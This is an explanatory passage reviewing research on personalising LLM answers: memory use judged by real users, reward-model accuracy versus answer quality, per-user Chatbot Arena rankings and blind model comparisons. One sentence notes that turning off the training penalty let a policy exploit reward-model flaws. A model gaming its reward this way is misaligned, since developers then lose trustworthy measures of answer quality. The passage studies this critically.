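In all of these tests, researchers decided which use of a preference was right. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) argues that simulated users and LLM judges may overstate how well personalisation works, and that real people should judge the results. The October 2026 study *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* had 87 people judge results based on their own questions and memories.

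Participants ran a prompt in their own ChatGPT accounts to produce a profile and a list of recent questions. They could edit the profile and also added events from the past month. For each question, a program retrieved nine memories. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 then wrote one answer with the memories and one without. Participants chose the answer they would rather receive, without being told which one used the memories. After removing careless or incomplete responses, the researchers had 821 judgments.

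They also varied how strongly the prompt encouraged the model to use the memories. The conservative version allowed memories only where they would meaningfully improve the answer, the ordinary version where they were relevant, and the aggressive version wherever possible.

| Condition | Preferred the answer without memory | Preferred the answer with memory | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 40.6% | 43.3% | 16.1% |
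| Ordinary | 41.9% | 38.7% | 19.4% |
| Aggressive | 49.3% | 34.6% | 16.2% |
| Ordinary, GPT-5.2 only | 34.9% | 44.1% | 21.1% |
| Ordinary, Gemini 3.1 Pro only | 59.5% | 30.7% | 9.8% |
| Ordinary, Claude Opus 5 only | 36.5% | 48.1% | 15.4% |

The 3.2-point gap in the ordinary condition is too small to distinguish from a tie, because the margin of error would be about 6 points even if all 821 judgments had come from that condition. The 14.7-point gap against aggressive use is more convincing, since its margin would be about 11 points if each condition had about a third of the judgments. People tended to like how GPT-5.2 and Claude used memory and dislike how Gemini used it, which suggests that the value of memory depends on how a model uses it. Averaging over the three models hides this difference.

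These percentages don't describe everyday use, because the researchers screened the questions first. For each participant, an LLM compared up to 100 pairs of answers and kept the 15 in which memory had made the largest well-supported difference. Memory presumably changed less in most of the other pairs. The screening makes it easier to detect whether people like noticeable personalisation, but the results can't show how often memory improves an ordinary answer.

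It is also hard to tell whether a rating reflects the use of memory or the rest of the answer. One participant asked when to work on a presentation due the next afternoon. The answer with memory suggested starting at noon because the profile listed that as the user's most productive time. The participant rated the other answer "much better" without saying why. That answer was longer, had more headings, and included a final rehearsal that evening, so the participant may have had no objection to the use of memory.

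### Predicting whether people want memory used

For the modelling, the researchers kept only the 291 pairs in which the participant had called one answer "much better", because people repeated their weaker choices less reliably. Participants preferred the answer with memory in 45.0% of these pairs. GPT-5.2, used as a judge and given the memories, chose it in 67.2%. Skywork-Reward-V2, a general reward model, chose it in 81.1% when given the memories and in only 19.6% without them. The answers were the same both times, so adding the memories to its input was enough to make Skywork favour the answer that mentioned them. A developer relying on such a judge could conclude that memory was helping when users thought it wasn't.

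These judges were also poor at predicting individual choices. GPT-5.2 was right about 58% of the time, and Skywork was right 52.9% of the time with the memories and 58.8% without them. Always choosing the answer without memory would have been right 55.0% of the time. Giving GPT-5.2 explicit criteria for good memory use raised its accuracy only to 59.6%.

The researchers then trained their own model on the participants' choices. A language model first read labelled examples and proposed reasons why people had preferred one answer. After merging the duplicates, this gave 12 features in a typical run, such as length and whether the answer made unjustified assumptions about the user. The model combines them as

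P(memory answer preferred) = σ(b + w₁x₁ + … + w₁₂x₁₂).

Here σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model, each x is the value of a feature, most of which compare the two answers, and the weights w and the constant b come from the training choices. The researchers always tested the model on people whose choices were not in the training data, and it was right 72.8% of the time. Accuracy was 62.5% with only the three features about memory and 67.0% with only the other nine. The two largest weights were for more headings and greater length, followed by the memories' relevance to the question.

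The 55.0% baseline makes this result look better than it is. The published figures imply that people preferred the answer with memory in 57 of GPT-5.2's 110 pairs and 34 of Claude's 45, and the answer without memory in 96 of Gemini's 136. A rule based only on which model wrote the answers could therefore be right in 187 of the 291 pairs, or 64.3%. The trained model still beats this by more than 8 points, although some of its accuracy may come from detecting each model's typical length and layout.

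The model also uses the same weights for everyone, so it predicts how people in general react to an answer that uses their memories. It doesn't distinguish between someone who enjoys being reminded of last month's holiday and someone who finds it intrusive. The researchers didn't use the model to train an assistant, so it isn't known whether users would prefer an assistant trained this way.

### Does an accurate reward model lead to better answers?

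Developers want accurate reward models mainly because they expect accuracy to improve answers. Two studies of personalisation appear to disagree about whether it does.

Ma and colleagues report that a reward model's accuracy on Personalized RewardBench predicts how useful it will be. Each pair of answers in the benchmark has one that meets a user's rubric and one that avoids it. They tested six reward models in two ways. In the first, a small language model wrote 16 answers to each question and the reward model picked one. In the second, they used the reward model's scores to train the small model by reinforcement learning. In both tests, an LLM judge scored the answers against the user's rubric. The results below are averaged over the three domains.

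| Reward model | Accuracy | Score of the best of 16 | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork 8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork 1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork 3B | 66.8% | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |

The most accurate model gave the best answers both times. But the least accurate one, which was barely better than guessing, came second both times. Spearman's correlation compares two rankings of n models:

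ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and averages 0 if they are unrelated. For picking the best of 16, the squared differences add up to 26, so ρ is 1 − 156/210, or 0.26. For training, it is 0.37. With only six models, random rankings would reach 0.26 about a third of the time and 0.37 about a quarter of the time. Without the smallest InternLM2 model, the first correlation would be 0.70, which shows how much depends on a single model.

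Ma and colleagues also report a score of 0.92 out of 1 on NDCG, a measure that gives most weight to the top of a ranking. Nearly all of that score comes from putting the right model first. A ranking that did so but put the other five in reverse order would still score 0.90. The correlations are higher than the 0.03 to 0.14 reported for PersonalRewardBench, the older benchmark built from real choices, but six models are too few to establish that difference either.

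The training results are also erratic. The small model scored 0.136 before training, so training with two of the reward models made it worse. Ma and colleagues had turned off the usual penalty for moving too far from the original model, which makes it easier for training to exploit flaws in a reward model.

Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, reach the opposite conclusion. Their Pref-LaMP benchmark uses the titles that researchers gave their own papers. Given a paper's abstract, a reward model must score the real title above the title of a similar paper by someone else. The reward model then helps a language model write a new title by scoring the possible next words at each step. Success is measured by ROUGE-1, which counts how many words the new title shares with the real one.

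Across nine kinds of reward model, accuracy had a slight negative correlation with ROUGE-1 (−0.11 to −0.15, depending on the size of the writing model). With a seven-billion-parameter writing model, a general reward model that was 85% accurate and a personalised one that was 66% accurate both led to a ROUGE-1 score of 46.0 out of 100, compared with 45.5 without any reward model. Showing the writing model some of the author's other titles raised the score more, to 48.9. Yet the general reward model rated the titles it had guided above the unguided ones 99.9% of the time, so a developer shouldn't use the same reward model both to guide answers and to grade them.

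| | Personalized RewardBench | Pref-LaMP |
|---|---|---|
| Reward models | Six general ones, with no information about the user | Nine kinds, both general and personalised |
| How they influence the answer | Choosing a finished answer, or training the writer | Scoring each next word |
| Size of the writing model | 0.5 billion parameters | 0.5 to 7 billion |
| Measure of success | An LLM judge with the user's rubric | Words shared with the user's own title |
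| Test users | 2,830, with one question each | 126, with about 49 comparisons each |
| Correlation with accuracy | 0.26 and 0.37 (Spearman) | −0.11 to −0.15 (Kendall) |

Kendall's correlation also compares rankings but usually gives smaller values than Spearman's. Both sets of results are compatible with a weak relationship or none, so they conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them.

The designs also explain why accuracy might matter in one study and not the other. In Pref-LaMP, the wrong title belongs to a different paper, so a reward model can often reject it by checking which title fits the abstract. This is probably why the general models do so well. But the model that writes the titles already has the abstract, so it needs help with the author's style, not the subject. High accuracy on these pairs doesn't show that a reward model can recognize that style. ROUGE-1 may also miss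 improvements in style, since a title can suit its author without repeating the original's words.

Scoring unfinished text is also difficult because most of these reward models learned from complete titles. In *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026), a personalised ranking model beat four general reward models on all nine datasets when it chose among 64 finished answers. Using the ranking model to guide a single answer as the writer produced it gave only a small part of that gain. The measure was again overlap with a reference text, so the difference doesn't come only from replacing ROUGE with a judge.

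In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), the most accurate judge on a fixed test wasn't always the best one to train with, and the length of training mattered. With one type of judge, the policy (the model being trained) that learned from a tuned version peaked at a rating of 803 and then fell to 501. At that point, the policy trained with the untuned version was ahead, at 542.

Ma and colleagues' results support including the most accurate reward model among the candidates, but not rejecting another just because it is less accurate. Rezk and colleagues' results are a good reason not to choose a reward model for word-by-word guidance by accuracy alone. They didn't test choosing among finished answers, so accuracy may still be useful there. Neither study asked users which answers they preferred. For the mother's assistant, a developer would have to generate class cards and exam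 notes with each candidate reward model, used as it will be in the finished product, and let her compare them with answers generated without one.

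## Ranking models for individual users

Someone who pays for one assistant needs to choose the model that will serve them best over hundreds of requests. The mother who writes class cards and exam notes may like one model's joke today but be better served by another model overall. A single comparison is weak evidence because a model writes a different answer each time, so a useful ranking needs many prompts. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) had nine models answer 497 prompts five times each, and scored the answers by an average user's estimated tastes. Random variation between a model's answers to the same prompt affected the scores about as much as how well the model suited the prompt (standard deviations of 0.56 and 0.54 on the Bradley-Terry scale).

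### One ranking per user

Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, made separate rankings for individual users of Chatbot Arena. The public dataset has 13,383 users, and they kept the 115 who had voted at least 25 times. These users each wrote an average of 59 different prompts, and their votes cover 20 models. The votes date from 2023, so the rankings themselves are useless for choosing a model now.

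They ranked the models for each user by Bradley-Terry and by Elo, a rating system from chess. Every model starts at 1000, and each vote changes two ratings:

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

new R_A = R_A + 32 × (S − E_A).

R_A and R_B are the current ratings, E_A is the predicted result for model A, and S is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. If model A is rated 950 and model B is rated 1050, the formula gives A a 36% chance of winning. If the mother picks A's answer, A gains 32 × 0.64 = 20.5 points and B loses the same amount. If she picks B's answer, B gains only 11.5 points, because it was already rated higher.

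Elo gives recent votes more weight, so the same votes in a different order can produce different ratings. Bradley-Terry weights all votes equally, which makes more sense for models that don't change. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Chatbot Arena began with Elo and later switched to Bradley-Terry.

Gârbacea and colleagues then calculated how closely each user's ranking matched the overall one, leaving out models the user had never voted on.

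| | Elo | Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|
| Mean correlation with the overall ranking | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| Lowest and highest | −0.32 and 0.90 | −0.55 and 0.75 |
| Users below 0.5 | 70% | 94% |
| Users with a statistically significant correlation | 43% | 10% |

They conclude that a single leaderboard is "actively misleading" as a guide to choosing a model for most users.

### Could noise explain it?

Each vote compares two models, so if 59 votes are spread over 20 models, each model appears in about six. A win rate from six votes has a standard error of √(0.25/6), or about 0.2. A model with a true win rate of 50% will often seem to win 30% or 70% of the time.

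Suppose all users have exactly the same tastes, and let s be the standard deviation of the models' true win rates. If e is the standard error of one user's observed win rates, that user's correlation with the overall ranking should be roughly

s / √(s² + e²).

With s = 0.1 and e = 0.2, the correlation would be 0.45 even if all users agreed, which is close to the Elo average. A user with 25 votes sees each model two or three times, and would have a correlation of a little over 0.4 even if s were 0.15. But if s were 0.2, the user with 59 votes should have a correlation of 0.71, and real disagreement would have to explain part of the gap between that and the Elo average. Gârbacea and colleagues don't report s, the spread of win rates, so the Elo result is consistent with anything from no disagreement to a fair amount.

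The confidence interval for the mean Elo correlation, 0.39 to 0.48, doesn't answer this question because it only reflects uncertainty about the average across users. Noise in each user's ranking lowers that average no matter how many users there are.

The Bradley-Terry average of 0.04 is harder to interpret. Both methods use the same votes, so the difference between 0.04 and Elo's 0.43 must come from the calculation. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that Bradley-Terry is more sensitive to individual preferences, while Elo smooths them towards the crowd's. But a user's Elo ratings are calculated only from that user's votes, so they contain no information about the crowd's preferences.

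One likely cause is that Bradley-Terry estimates are unreliable with so few votes. Aiyer and Shao (2026) note in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* that when two models are compared repeatedly, the estimated difference between them becomes infinite if one wins every time. A model that wins 80% of its comparisons has a 26% chance of winning all six. When several models are undefeated, their order may depend on where the program stops calculating. This could push many users' correlations towards zero even if everyone agreed. But undefeated models should still rank near the top, so this may not explain the whole drop. The code also needs checking.

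Two controls could separate differences in taste from noise. The first replaces each user's votes with the same number of votes drawn at random from all users. If rankings from these mixed samples also have average correlations of 0.43 and 0.04, the original results are not evidence that users differ. The second splits each user's votes into two random halves and ranks the models from each. Both rankings will be noisy, but if users differ, a user's two rankings should match each other better than they match other users' rankings.

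Gârbacea and colleagues report neither control, and nobody else appears to have published one for these users. *PerfArena* (2026) already uses the method to test whether models rank differently in different programming languages. It shuffles the language labels and checks whether the rankings become more alike. The same test is possible for individual users with the 2023 votes, which include user identifiers, but not with the data used in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026), which don't identify the voters.

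If a user's two halves did match, the cause might be what the user asks about rather than their taste. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025) produces a separate ranking for each prompt, on the grounds that different models are better at different prompts. Someone who asks only about history could therefore have a stable and unusual ranking. The distinction between taste and topic matters for a theory of taste, but less for a person choosing a model, who needs one that suits both their tastes and their questions.

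### Predicting a ranking from topic and style

Gârbacea and colleagues also tried to predict each user's ratings from what the user asked about and how they wrote. For example, one user asked mainly about history and government, while another covered more than 20 topics. The researchers gave a neural network 10 numbers describing each user's topics and 768 describing their style, such as whether they wrote in complete sentences. They trained it on 97 users and tested it on the other 18.

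Compared with predicting the average ratings for everyone, the network reduced the error by 35% for Elo and 12% for Bradley-Terry. If this holds up, it is evidence that noise isn't the whole explanation. But the researchers chose the networks' designs by their error on the same 18 users, so the results look better than they would on new people. The error in the ratings also doesn't show how often the network would pick the right model for someone.

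### Newer votes and a smaller gain

Fradkin and colleagues use 128,317 English-language votes from 2024 and 2025 to estimate how widely tastes vary across the population. The average user slightly prefers an answer with a table, for instance, but 42% prefer one without. They then simulate users with these varied tastes, which avoids ranking models from a few votes per person.

Of the ten models compared, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best for the average user, but 53% of the simulated users had a different best model. When each user got their own best model, they preferred its answers to Gemini's only 55% of the time. That figure counts the 47% who kept Gemini as ties, so those who switched must have preferred their new model about 59% of the time. When the program had to learn a user's tastes from past choices, the overall preference rate was 51% after 10 choices and 53% after 40.

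Telling Gemini what the user liked worked better than switching models. When Gemini received up to four short instructions, such as a request for brief answers, simulated users preferred the resulting answers to its ordinary ones 68% of the time. Much of this gain came from adding or removing links, and a broken link still earns credit in the scoring.

No person judged these choices. The votes also can't show whether tastes differ between people or each person's taste changes from one vote to the next, as Fradkin and colleagues acknowledge. If much of the variation is within people, a personal ranking will be less useful than these figures suggest.

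### Vibe-testing

Many people already choose models by trying them on their own tasks, which they call vibe-testing. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 volunteers, nearly all technical, and found that 82% had done this. When judging answers, 92% considered correctness, 59% clarity and 41% how well the answer fitted their work. The researchers also collected 40 public comparisons from YouTube, Reddit, blogs and news sites. They concluded that people personalise both what they ask and how they judge the answers.

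They then automated both parts for programming tasks. They wrote four personas: a beginner, an intermediate learner, an AI researcher and an advanced developer. A language model rewrote 100 standard problems as each persona might ask them. One problem is to write a function that checks whether two numbers differ in exactly one bit. The beginner asks for readable code to paste into a notebook, explanations before each block and a few small experiments to try. The advanced developer asks for only the code and a very brief note on how it works and how efficient it is.

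If only one model's code was correct, that model won. Otherwise, LLM judges compared the answers from the persona's point of view. The table shows the percentage of comparisons the first model in each pair won, with the original prompts and then with the rewritten ones.

| Models | Beginner | Intermediate | Researcher | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 against GPT-OSS-20B | 3 → 77 | 1 → 55 | 8 → 43 | 91 → 58 |
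| GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o | 9 → 94 | 16 → 77 | 63 → 97 | 88 → 82 |
| Gemini 3 Pro against Gemma 3 4B | 48 → 93 | 53 → 90 | 48 → 97 | 66 → 70 |
| Qwen3-32B against Qwen3-14B | 54 → 54 | 62 → 67 | 53 → 62 | 38 → 54 |

A clear preference reversed in five of the 16 cases. For the beginner and the intermediate learner, GPT-5.1 went from losing to winning against both GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-4o. For the advanced developer, the larger Qwen model overtook the smaller one. Rewording the prompts without adding anything about the persona changed the win rates by at most 8 points.

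The ranking also reversed between personas with the original prompts, which are identical for every persona. GPT-5.1 won 3% of comparisons with GPT-OSS-20B for the beginner and 91% for the advanced developer. GPT-5.1 tends to give a short solution by default, while GPT-OSS-20B gives tutorial-style explanations. When the beginner's prompt asked for explanations, GPT-5.1 supplied them and usually won. A prompt that doesn't state preferences therefore mainly tests a model's default style, which matters less to someone who normally says what they want.

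Six graduate students checked 32 of the comparisons, with at least two students judging each. On the 24 with original prompts, the students agreed with each other 94% of the time and with the LLM judges 89% of the time. On the eight with rewritten prompts, they agreed with each other 40% of the time and with the LLM judges 50% of the time. Judges choosing at random between the two answers and a tie would agree about a third of the time. The LLM judges agreed with each other on all eight, but the researchers had selected comparisons on which those judges agreed.

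Itzhak and colleagues call the result for rewritten prompts inconclusive. There were only eight comparisons, and the answers were long enough that some students skimmed them. The students also had to judge technical requests that they wouldn't have made themselves. These difficulties could explain the disagreement, but so could a bias that the LLM judges share. The choice of judges did matter in one case, where excluding judges that were also competing lowered GPT-5.1's win rate against GPT-OSS-20B for the advanced developer from 58% to 40%. The reversals after rewriting are therefore a finding about LLM judges, and people might not make the same choices.

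### A blind test for one person or a team

The mother can get a more reliable result by comparing two models instead of 20. Fifty votes on one pair have a standard error of 0.07, compared with 0.2 when 59 votes cover 20 models. *PRISM-X* (2026) also keeps the number of models small by having each participant talk to four and rank them directly.

She should start with about 50 real requests for one purpose, such as class cards, in her usual wording. She should send each request to both models in a new conversation, with the same instructions and stored memories. Fifty different requests are better than ten requests repeated five times, because repetition averages out random variation in the answers but not the effect of which requests she chose.

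A friend or a short program should remove the models' names, randomly choose which answer goes on the left, and keep the record of which model wrote which answer until the user has finished. Both answers should be complete before she sees them, so that speed doesn't reveal the model. She then records which answer she would rather have received, or a tie. She can also write down her guess at which model wrote each answer. If she is usually right, the blinding has failed. Repeating about 15 pairs a week later, with the sides swapped, would show whether her choices are stable enough to rely on.

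The next table, which excludes ties, shows how many wins one model needs before the result would have less than a 5% chance of occurring if the user had no real preference. It also shows how often the test would detect real preferences of two different sizes.

| Comparisons | Wins needed | Detects a true 60% preference | Detects a true 70% preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 13% | 42% |
| 50 | 33 | 24% | 78% |
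| 100 | 61 | 46% | 98% |
| 200 | 115 | 79% | Over 99% |

Fifty comparisons are a reasonable minimum for detecting a strong preference. That is usually too few to detect a preference of about 59%, the average implied for simulated users who switched models, and reliably detecting a 55% preference would take nearly 800. She should decide on the number in advance, because stopping as soon as one model is ahead makes a false result much more likely. Three models make three pairs to compare, so she should raise the threshold for 50 comparisons to 34 wins.

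Her decision also depends on how much money and effort switching would take. If the models cost the same and she hasn't subscribed to either, she can choose the one that is ahead, since a mistake would do little harm. If switching means paying more or moving years of stored conversations, she should wait until the rival has at least 33 wins out of 50. Before switching, she should also compare the two models after giving both the same short instruction about her tastes, as this may remove the difference.

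Exam notes need a separate test from cards. If one model wins 35 of 50 comparisons for cards and 15 of 50 for notes, the combined score is a tie, even though the user strongly prefers that model for cards and the other for notes.

A team should have every member judge the same pairs independently and look at each member's results before combining them. With 50 comparisons each, two members' win rates must differ by about 20 percentage points to be good evidence that the members need different models.

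An LLM judge could make more comparisons than any person has time for, but the team would have to check it against each member's blind choices. Li and colleagues ranked models with SenseJudge, their judge based on individual annotators' preferences, and compared the result with a public leaderboard. But agreement with the crowd's ranking doesn't show that the judge can find the best model for one person.
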